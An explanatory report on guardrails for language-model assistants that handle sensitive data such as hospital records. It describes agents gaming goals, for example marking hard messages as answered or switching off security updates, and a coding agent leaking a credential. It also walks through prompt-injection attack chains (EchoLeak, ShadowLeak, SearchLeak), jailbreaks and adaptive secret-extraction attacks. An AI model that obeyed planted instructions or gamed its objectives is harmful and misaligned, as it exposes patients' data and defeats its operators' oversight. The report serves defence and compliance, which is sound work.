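# How organisations should set guardrails and autonomy for language-model products that handle sensitive data

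## What can go wrong when a language model handles sensitive data?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word (a "token") at a time. With enough training, it can answer questions, summarise files and write letters. Organisations usually use a language-model product, which is software built around the model, including its instructions, data sources, tools and safeguards. Hospitals, banks, law firms and public authorities are connecting these products to sensitive data, whose disclosure or alteration would break a law, a contract or a duty of confidence, or cause serious harm. Each organisation must decide which guardrails to put in place and how much autonomy to allow. Guardrails are measures that restrict what the model reads, says or does, and autonomy is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval.

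### From request to action

When a user types a request, the product's software puts it into a longer text called the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The context usually contains the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new request, and often documents as well. Because the model was not trained on the organisation's own files, the software searches those files for passages that seem relevant and inserts them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this technique, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. To search by meaning, many products convert each passage and each question into a point in a mathematical space and fetch the passages nearest to the question.

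The model then produces text, which can include an answer for the user and tool calls. A tool call is a request for software outside the model to do something, such as search records or send an email. The surrounding program recognises the call, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. A product that repeats this loop to choose and carry out actions, often many in a row, is an agent. Because the model can only access a database or mail server through this program, an organisation can place limits either in the instructions the model reads or in the program that acts on its output.

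Much of the technology already exists for a hospital assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up their records and drafts or sends replies. At BJC HealthCare and the medical school of Washington University in St Louis, where clinicians receive more than 5 million patient messages a year, a tool from the medical-records company Epic reads each incoming message, consults the relevant parts of the record and drafts a response. WashU reports that a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft before anything is sent. Epic also sells an assistant that talks to patients directly and, according to Epic, can draw on visit notes, lab results and past messages. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that the conversational version first launched at a hospital in March 2026, and that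 a platform on which hospitals can build their own agents without writing code will be widely available in 2027.

Security agencies are more cautious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice would clearly rule out a hospital assistant that sends its own replies.

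### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of text. In a hospital's product, that sequence might include the hospital's rules, a patient's message and a letter scanned in from another clinic, and the model generates its response from all of it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that programmers have largely learned to prevent. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed value separately so that the database never treats the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix is unavailable for language models because they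 only predict the next token and do not separate commands from values. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a computer-security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and says an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without one.

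Developers try to distinguish the sources of text in a model's context by tagging each part as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these tags affect a model's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity while the model processed identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in which the model had written out its reasoning. With correct tags, the average probability the probe assigned to the reasoning passages being the model's own reasoning was 85%. It was 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. In this conversation, the probe's results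 depended on the writing style, and the tags made almost no difference.

That conversation was a case study on a single small open model, but the effect also predicts whether attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% where probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they measured the most. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews defences against such attacks and concludes that marking sources and training models to rank instructions only partly reduce the risk.

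### Five routes to harm

The missing boundary causes many failures, but not all. Things can go wrong with sensitive data in five ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

*A user extracts data they are not allowed to see.* Suppose the hospital assistant can open any record and only its written instructions forbid it to discuss other patients. A patient who wants a neighbour's test results then only has to persuade the model to ignore those instructions. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its operator's or developer's rules, and users often disguise the request as fiction or education. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who overrides the instructions and obtains a list of every patient with HIV. It also warns about patient-facing chatbots that remember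 conversations, and recommends keeping the memory separate for each authenticated user.

*Planted instructions hijack the model.* An attacker can do this without an account by planting instructions in content the model reads, such as a clinical note imported from elsewhere or a document attached to a message. The instructions direct the assistant to do something its operator never wanted, such as forwarding a record. This attack is called prompt injection. Simon Willison, who coined the term, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people have stretched it to cover jailbreaks, and that developers who confuse the two dismiss the danger as someone else's problem.

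Hijacking can harm a patient even if no data leaks. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 108 simulated consultations in which a program slipped hidden instructions into the patient's side of the dialogue. The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of them, compared with 4 of 108 consultations without the hidden instructions. Those models were small and are now old, but three flagship models of 2025 did little better in a follow-up, recommending thalidomide to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs. The experiment makes the strong assumption that the attacker already controls software between the patient and the model, so it measures how readily models accept planted medical claims, not how easily an outsider could plant them.

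*The model can overstep or make mistakes without being attacked.* An assistant might attach one patient's lab result to a reply to another patient. Or a manager might tell it to reduce the number of unanswered messages, and it marks the difficult ones as answered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe this second pattern, in which an agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. In their example, an agent that has to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require a restart.

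*Access is configured too widely.* The assistant needs to read one patient's record at a time, but the IT department, to save trouble, gives it an account that can open every record and edit medication lists. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The joint guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The mistake may go unnoticed for months. It can do harm by itself, as when a receptionist asks an innocent question and the assistant's answer draws on psychiatric notes that the records system would never have shown them. Most importantly, the breadth of access determines how much an attacker gains, or how far an error spreads, when one of the other failures occurs.

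*A supplier exposes the data.* The hospital's text passes through the systems of a model provider and often of several other firms. One of them may keep a log of patients' messages and lose it in a breach, or may ship a faulty update. Something similar happened in January 2026, when Microsoft found that Copilot Chat, its assistant for office workers, was summarising emails in users' drafts and sent folders even where the customer had labelled them confidential and set a policy to keep Copilot out. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that a fix followed in February. A notice about the bug also appeared on a support page for NHS staff in England; the NHS said that the summaries stayed with the people who had written the emails and that no patient information was exposed, according to Ada Derana, a Sri Lankan news outlet. Microsoft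 also said that nobody had gained unauthorised access. The harm was therefore slight, but the protection failed even though the customers had configured the product correctly.

### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison's test for theft by prompt injection requires no knowledge of how the model works. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could have created. Even the ability to load a picture from the web or show the user a link to click can be enough to send data out, because the address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server.

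He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a hole between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Researchers were still finding weaknesses in July 2026, when, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. According to the same article, one team found that any extension installed in a user's browser could trigger Anthropic's browser assistant and make it read the user's email.

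The hospital assistant meets all three conditions by design, because it reads records, reads messages from the public, and replies to them. An attacker who is a patient, or who has taken over a patient's account, needs no hidden channel because the assistant delivers the data in its ordinary replies.

Theft of this kind needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it, provided that software enforces the removal and the hospital does not merely ask the model to comply. What remains differs from case to case:

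- Without private data, the assistant answers from public pages about opening hours and vaccinations. It has nothing to steal. A planted instruction could still make it give a pregnant woman dangerous advice.
- Without untrusted content, it works only on text that hospital staff have written, such as internal protocols and their own notes. Outsiders can no longer reach it, but it can misread a chart, and a curious employee can still use it to look up a colleague.
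- Without a way out, it stores drafts inside the records system and can neither send them nor load anything from the web. Stolen data then has nowhere to go. If the assistant may also edit medication lists, though, a planted instruction can change a dose, and once a clinician approves a manipulated draft the way out is open again.

The hospital can hardly stop the assistant from reading patients' messages, since that is its job, so it has to work on the other two conditions. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed these flaws by working on the last condition, blocking the specific route a researcher had found for getting data out. Meta has since based a design rule for agents, the Rule of Two, on a similar list of three conditions.

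### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. EchoLeak required no click from the victim, unlike a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. In that earlier flaw, a malicious email caused the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link.

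Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations that the employee can open. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but in the demonstration an attacker only had to send the employee an email to extract data. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary office matter, the search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email, picked out the most sensitive item in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image. The employee's chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

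According to the original disclosure, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, anything in Copilot's context could leak in this way. That included the chat history, whatever files and messages the search had fetched, and details loaded in advance such as the names of the user and the organisation. Four protections stood in the path of the data, and each of them failed:

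| Protection | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with planted instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers | It missed some of the formats in which one can write a link |
| Content security policy | Let the chat page load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |
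| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer drew on | The planted instructions told the model to leave the email out |

Two of the four, the classifier and the references, depended on a model's judgement. The other two were ordinary software and failed because their rules had gaps. Using code instead of a model therefore doesn't guarantee reliability, because a rule in code works only for the cases its author thought of.

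Ravia calls the fault a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation caused the model to retrieve data from inside it. To his knowledge, no customer setting would have prevented the attack. His employer sells protection against such attacks, but the fix is consistent with his account, since Microsoft made it on its own servers in May 2025 and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the risky links and images from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had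 used the flaw against a customer.

These repairs left fewer ways to get instructions in and data out, but the model still had no boundary between the two, and variants of the attack followed. The same month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported ShadowLeak, which did much the same to ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data away came from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the victim had to click a link. Microsoft had by then added a safeguard that turns any image in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser had already loaded the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen.

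## Where does the data go, and what does the law require?

EchoLeak and the attacks that followed it moved data along unintended routes. A language-model product also copies data when it works as designed, and the copies differ in who can read them and how long they are kept. For example, a patient who takes HIV medication might write to the hospital to ask whether a new rash could be a side effect. The assistant looks up her medication list and latest blood test and drafts a reply. By the time a nurse reads the draft, the name of the drug may be in six places outside the medical record.

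### Six copies of one record

The prompt is the context that the hospital's software sends to the model for one request. Answering does not change the model, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next. But any company that handles the prompt on its way to the model can keep it.

Before the patient wrote, the hospital had built an index to make its documents searchable by meaning. It cut them into passages and stored each one with an embedding, the list of numbers that marks its point in the mathematical space. Embeddings can reveal the original text, even though they look anonymous. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings, and recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. An index therefore needs the same protection as the records. If a clinic corrects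 or deletes a note, the old passage stays searchable until someone updates the index.

Some products also have a memory, a database that stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. It could add the patient's HIV medication to a prompt months later, when her husband uses the same login to ask about a flu jab.

Logs are easy to overlook because engineers manage them. Developers need to see a model's inputs and outputs to investigate strange answers, so they often record entire prompts. People who aren't allowed to open a medical record may then be able to read large parts of it in a monitoring tool.

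The remaining two copies are outside the hospital. One is on the servers of the model provider and its subcontractors. The other exists only if somebody uses the text to train a model, which may then memorise passages and reproduce them for strangers. The only dependable way to remove one patient's data from a trained model is to train it again without it. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous.

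| Copy | Who can read it | How long it stays | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every company that passes it on or runs the model | Seconds, or longer if someone caches it | Send only the fields the question needs |
| Search index | Anyone whose searches it answers, and its administrators | Until someone updates or deletes it | Carry over permissions and deletions from the records system |
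| Product memory | Whoever uses the account later | Often indefinitely | Switch it off, or separate it by patient and set an expiry date |
| Hospital's logs | Engineers, support staff, the monitoring supplier | As configured, often months | Log a reference to the record in place of its text, and restrict access |
| Supplier's servers | The supplier's staff and subcontractors, and any intruder | From no storage to weeks or more, depending on the contract | Agree on zero retention and use few suppliers |
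| Training set | Potentially every user of the resulting model | As long as anyone uses the model | Forbid training in the contract |

A court can override a deletion schedule, so not storing data protects it better than promising to delete it. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

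### Whose access rights should the search use?

A records system checks a user's permissions before it opens a file. A program that builds a search index has to read every file, so the IT department gives it an account that can open everything. If the assistant then answers questions through that same account, the user's own permissions are not checked. The index returns the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model writes them into its answer, even if they come from files the user isn't allowed to open.

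This is how a receptionist can end up learning what is in psychiatric notes she isn't allowed to open. She asks the assistant why a patient missed his last three appointments. The closest matching passage is a note about his admission to a psychiatric ward, and the assistant tells her about it. She needed no jailbreak and may have meant no harm, but a nosy colleague could ask the same question on purpose. This is a simple case of the confused deputy problem, in which a user gets information through a highly privileged assistant that she could not have opened herself.

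The same thing can happen with actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has write access to the whole file system. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its own permissions allow both. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the audit log because a trusted agent carried them out, which delays detection.

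The remedy is to run every search with the access rights of the person asking. One way is for the software to pass the user's own credentials to the records system, which applies the same rules as if the user had opened the file directly. Permissions are then always up to date, but the assistant is limited to the searches the records system supports. The other way is to store a list of permitted readers with each passage and have the index filter out passages the user may not see. This is faster and allows search by meaning, but the copied list can be out of date. If it updates overnight, a nurse who leaves the oncology ward at noon can still search oncology notes until that night's update. The joint guidance warns of a worse version, in which the software checks permissions once at start-up and keeps using that result.

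In either design, the filter has to run before the text reaches the model. An instruction such as "do not reveal psychiatric notes to reception staff" leaves the notes in the context and relies on the model not to disclose them.

Patients' messages complicate the rule, because the person asking is not an employee. The software should tie the session to the patient's verified identity and search only that patient's record, even if the message names someone else. The search should also exclude anything in the record that the patient may not see, such as a warning that a relative gave in confidence. When the assistant drafts a reply for a clinician to send, the search should return only what both the clinician and the patient may read, because the patient will receive the text.

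Limiting the assistant's search to files the asker can open does not prevent every leak. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot had this limit, because the planted email exploited the employee's own access. The search also inherits every mistake in the asker's permissions. Many organisations have folders that are accidentally open to all staff, unnoticed by anyone. Search by meaning finds them on the first relevant question, so organisations should clean up permissions before the assistant goes live.

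### The Copilot labelling fault

In Copilot, confidentiality labels are a second control on top of the employee's access rights. The January 2026 fault disabled the labels for some folders but left the access rights intact.

Microsoft admitted in a service notice, quoted by Windows Central, that emails with a confidential label "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat". Fox News reported that Microsoft attributed the fault to a coding error. The fault did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar points out that a sent email usually includes the earlier messages in its thread, so incoming mail was probably exposed too. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* describes the repair as a configuration update.

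The summaries went only to people who could already open the emails, but a label of this kind restricts where a text may go, while access rights determine only who can read it. To summarise an email, the software must put it into a prompt, and from there the text can reach logs and other systems that the customer wanted to keep it out of. Hospitals that use Copilot have to consider both access rights and labels. Sherwood Forest Hospitals, an NHS trust in England, has a staff guide that covers using Copilot with confidential matters. Staff can learn from a guide when to label an email, but not whether the label is currently working. The trust could check this by placing labelled dummy emails in every folder and asking the assistant about them after each update.

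### What redaction leaves behind

A hospital can also make the copies less revealing. Redaction deletes identifying details from a text. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes and stores the key separately, so that the hospital can reverse the step. In the rash example, ordinary software would look up the patient's record, send the model a message from "Patient 1", and put the real name back into the finished draft, so the model would not need to receive her name.

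Both methods deal well with details that have a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, record numbers and most names, but less well with free text. A program may miss a misspelt surname, or a name that is also an ordinary word, such as Will. More importantly, a text can identify someone without containing any identifier. If a message mentions that its writer is the only midwife on a small island and has a rare bone cancer, she can still be identified after her name is removed. Ordinary facts can also identify someone when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of five-digit postcode, date of birth and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population.

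US health privacy law gives hospitals two ways to treat data as de-identified. The first is to remove 18 types of identifier, including all dates more precise than a year, all ages over 89 (which the hospital may group as "90 or older") and nearly all places smaller than a state, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify anyone. The second is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is easy to apply but poorly suited to medical messages, because removing the date a patient started a drug leaves a model unable to assess whether the drug caused a rash. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days preserves the intervals between them, but the shifted data doesn't meet the requirements of the first method, so the hospital needs an expert's determination.

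EU law treats pseudonymised data as personal data for anyone who can reasonably reverse the process. In a September 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot realistically reverse it. The hospital, which holds the key, keeps its duties either way. Pseudonymisation mainly reduces the damage when one of the outside copies leaks.

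### Dragos's two million baited prompts

Until recently, customers had little evidence of how often copies of their data held by suppliers leak, because they can't see into suppliers' servers. Dragos, a US industrial security company, found a way to test for leaks from outside. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), describes an experiment with about two million prompts, each containing canary tokens. A canary token is bait that nobody has an honest reason to use, so any use of it shows that someone has read the text around it.

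The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), each planted secret could be found in only one place, so when someone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt had leaked and where it had gone.

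Intruders broke into at least three inference providers, companies that run models for others. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of those requests never reached a model because the provider rejected them, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. No setting that governs what happens after the model answers could have helped. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider does not routinely store prompts or answers. Moore wrote that such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

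Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, which passes each request to the cheapest seller of a given model, some sellers had switched on logging and were reading the requests they received. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. A key this person tested had reached the marketplace through another company's router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

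Dragos reports that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two thirds. The Hacker News reports that the lab's systems also opened links in prompts sent to US companies hosting the same models, so choosing an American host did not keep the text away from the lab.

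OpenRouter, a service that distributes customers' requests among many providers, responded within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these removals were only a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting Dragos's method for regular checks.

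Some of the suspicious activity may have an innocent explanation. The Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically, including links from requests marked for zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, adds that MiniMax has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and found no other sign of disclosure to third parties. Such a scanner still stores part of a prompt that the customer asked not to have stored. It also would not explain why somebody posted one link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent it. Within two minutes of that post, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link.

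The experiment probably understates how many prompts outsiders read, because it detects only readers who use the bait. It would miss someone who collects medical histories but ignores AWS keys. But the results can't be used to estimate the probability that a given hospital's data will leak, because Dragos did not sample providers at random, and it found the worst practices among resellers and routers that a hospital has no need to use. Dragos also sells security products, though OpenRouter acted on the findings after its own investigation, and several providers have since published their own notices.

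Those notices show how data gets copied in ways no customer would have thought to ask about. Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials from security researchers. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a breach at Fireworks AI, another provider, exposed chats between the note-taking company Notion's assistant and some of its users, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

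Dragos recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model, avoiding reseller marketplaces, and checking that privacy settings really change where requests go. The provider could still suffer a breach. A hospital can avoid that risk by running an open model on its own machines, though Dragos considers this sensible for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950. Running the model locally also makes the hospital responsible for security that a provider would otherwise handle. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, a free program that a hospital might well install to run models. The intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode, and also retrieved the chat histories and logs of 18 agents.

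### GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so it covers all six copies. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care under a duty of professional secrecy, but it does not automatically extend to training a supplier's model.

The principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. If the medication list and one blood test are enough to answer the question about the rash, the hospital should not send the model twenty years of notes. A related principle forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, including in logs and product memory. The regulation contains no test for what is necessary. A hospital could argue that the model gives safer answers when given the whole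 record. This will sometimes be true, but the hospital has to be able to show why, and comparing answers with and without the extra notes would be better support than a supplier's assurance.

The duty of security is equally open-ended, requiring measures that are appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The regulation names encryption and pseudonymisation as examples but doesn't mention prompt injection. Prompt injection is publicly known, though, so a hospital that ignores it would struggle to call its measures appropriate. The hospital also needs a contract with each supplier that processes its data. The contract must bind the supplier to the hospital's documented instructions, make it seek authorisation before bringing in subcontractors, and oblige it to delete or return the data when the service ends. The hospital must notify the regulator of any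 breach that is likely to put people at risk within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The Dragos findings show the weak point in this rule, since a supplier can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Large-scale use of health data always requires one, so a hospital assistant will nearly always need it. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The map of copies is a good start on this. If the remaining risk is high, the hospital must consult the regulator before launch. Below that level, the hospital decides how much risk is acceptable.

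The rule on automated decisions is the most directly relevant to autonomy. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An assistant that turns down a request for an urgent appointment probably makes such a decision, while one that sends directions to the car park does not. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to, but for health data the only exceptions are explicit consent and a law serving a substantial public interest.

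Adding a person does not necessarily take a product outside the rule. EU regulators' guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, which excludes a clerk who confirms whatever appears on the screen. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an urgency score might count as an automated decision if nurses routinely follow it. No court has decided when a nurse is considering a score rather than merely following it.

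### HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It protects a patient's description of a rash when she sends it to her hospital, but generally not when she types it into a consumer chatbot.

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires reasonable efforts to limit the information that an organisation uses, discloses or requests. It exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, requests by a provider for treatment, and disclosures to the patient. It does not exempt a hospital's own internal use of information for treatment, although hospitals sometimes assume it does. For internal use, the hospital has to identify which staff need access, to which kinds of information and under which conditions, and it may not use an entire medical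 record unless it can specifically justify doing so. An assistant whose account can open every record therefore fits the standard badly, even if it only helps with treatment. The standard again leaves the hospital to decide what is reasonable, and it has no separate version for software.

The rules for suppliers are more definite. A company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient data on the hospital's behalf is a "business associate", and the hospital needs a contract with it before sharing any. The contract must limit what the supplier may do with the data, require safeguards and breach reports, and provide for the data's return or destruction at the end where feasible. Subcontractors need equivalent contracts with the company that hired them. These contracts are still required under a zero-retention setting, because a model provider that processes a prompt is handling the data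 even if it stores nothing. The undisclosed routing through a marketplace that Dragos uncovered would send patient data to a company without the required contract, and the hospital would have no way of knowing. HIPAA requires the hospital to inform affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and it applies in addition to the GDPR. Its human oversight requirements cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. A hospital assistant can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does for the triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare services. It can also be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software usually needs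 this assessment if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment. An assistant that only reschedules appointments would probably not be high-risk on either ground, but one that tells a patient whether to stop taking a drug could well be a medical device.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The hospital therefore can't delete them all early to satisfy the GDPR, and has to limit what they contain and who can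 read them instead.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Under a separate duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, developers of AI systems in any risk class must ensure that people who deal directly with a system know that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A hospital assistant that answers patients by itself must therefore be recognisable as a machine.

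The Act requires human oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification. A hospital could comply by having a nurse approve every message, or perhaps by having her monitor messages as they are sent, with a button to stop them. Which of these is effective depends on how well people catch errors in practice, and the Act provides no measure of that.

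## Can a model keep secrets from the people who use it?

Data protection law leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the hospital. Some of the assistant's users will seek records they have no right to see, such as a patient who wants a neighbour's test results or a thief who has taken over somebody's account. If a record is in the model's context, the hospital depends on the model not to repeat it, or on a filter to block the reply.

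### The usual safeguards

The easiest safeguard to add is a written rule. The operator puts a sentence such as "never discuss other patients" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Such rules work with honest users and against many standard attacks. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that a rule against disclosure greatly weakened every extraction attack in its comparison, though those attacks were not designed to get past a defence.

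A model's developer can also train it to refuse, using many examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. This suits topics that are off limits to everyone, such as making nerve gas. The developer can't train the model on one hospital's rules about which receptionist may see which note.

Input classifiers are programs, often smaller language models, that read the user's message and estimate whether it is an attack. Output filters check the model's reply before the user sees it. Some are also models, while the simplest are a few lines of ordinary code that look for particular strings of characters.

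### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared these safeguards under repeated attack in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The attacker was a second AI system, told only that the prompt probably contained credentials. In each round it sent ten messages and scored the replies by how much they leaked. It then rewrote the five most successful messages for the next round and added approaches it had not yet tried. The attack was therefore adaptive, whereas most tests use a fixed list of messages.

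Replies scored from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed and a little for the chatbot's name or a long phrase from its prompt. In the long runs, the team attacked each defence until a reply scored at least 0.9, meaning nearly complete disclosure, or 500 rounds had passed. They sent more than 20,000 attacks in all.

| Defence | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | The prompt contains the secrets and some general instructions | Full disclosure in round 9 |
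| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a second model reject suspicious messages | Nearly complete disclosure in round 39 |
| Written rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Ranked instructions | The prompt states that it outranks the user | Round 247 |
| Repeated rules | The rules stand at both the start and the end of the prompt | Round 277 |
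| Everything except the output filter | The five defences above, combined | Fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no secret |
| Output filter | Code blocks replies that contain text from the prompt | No recorded leak |
| Everything | All defences combined | No recorded leak |

The defence that lasted until round 277 had leaked only one small fragment in the first 250 attacks, so a short test would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Breakthroughs came suddenly, after long stretches in which the attacker got little or nothing. In a study of twelve defences, Milad Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks defeat defences that do well on fixed tests.

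The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's safety filters switched off. To see whether the missing filters explained the leaks, the team tested three models with their normal safety settings but none of the added defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three, but reached its highest score only after 300 rounds. Each model was also used as its own attacker, so Claude's slower leak may partly reflect a weaker attacker.

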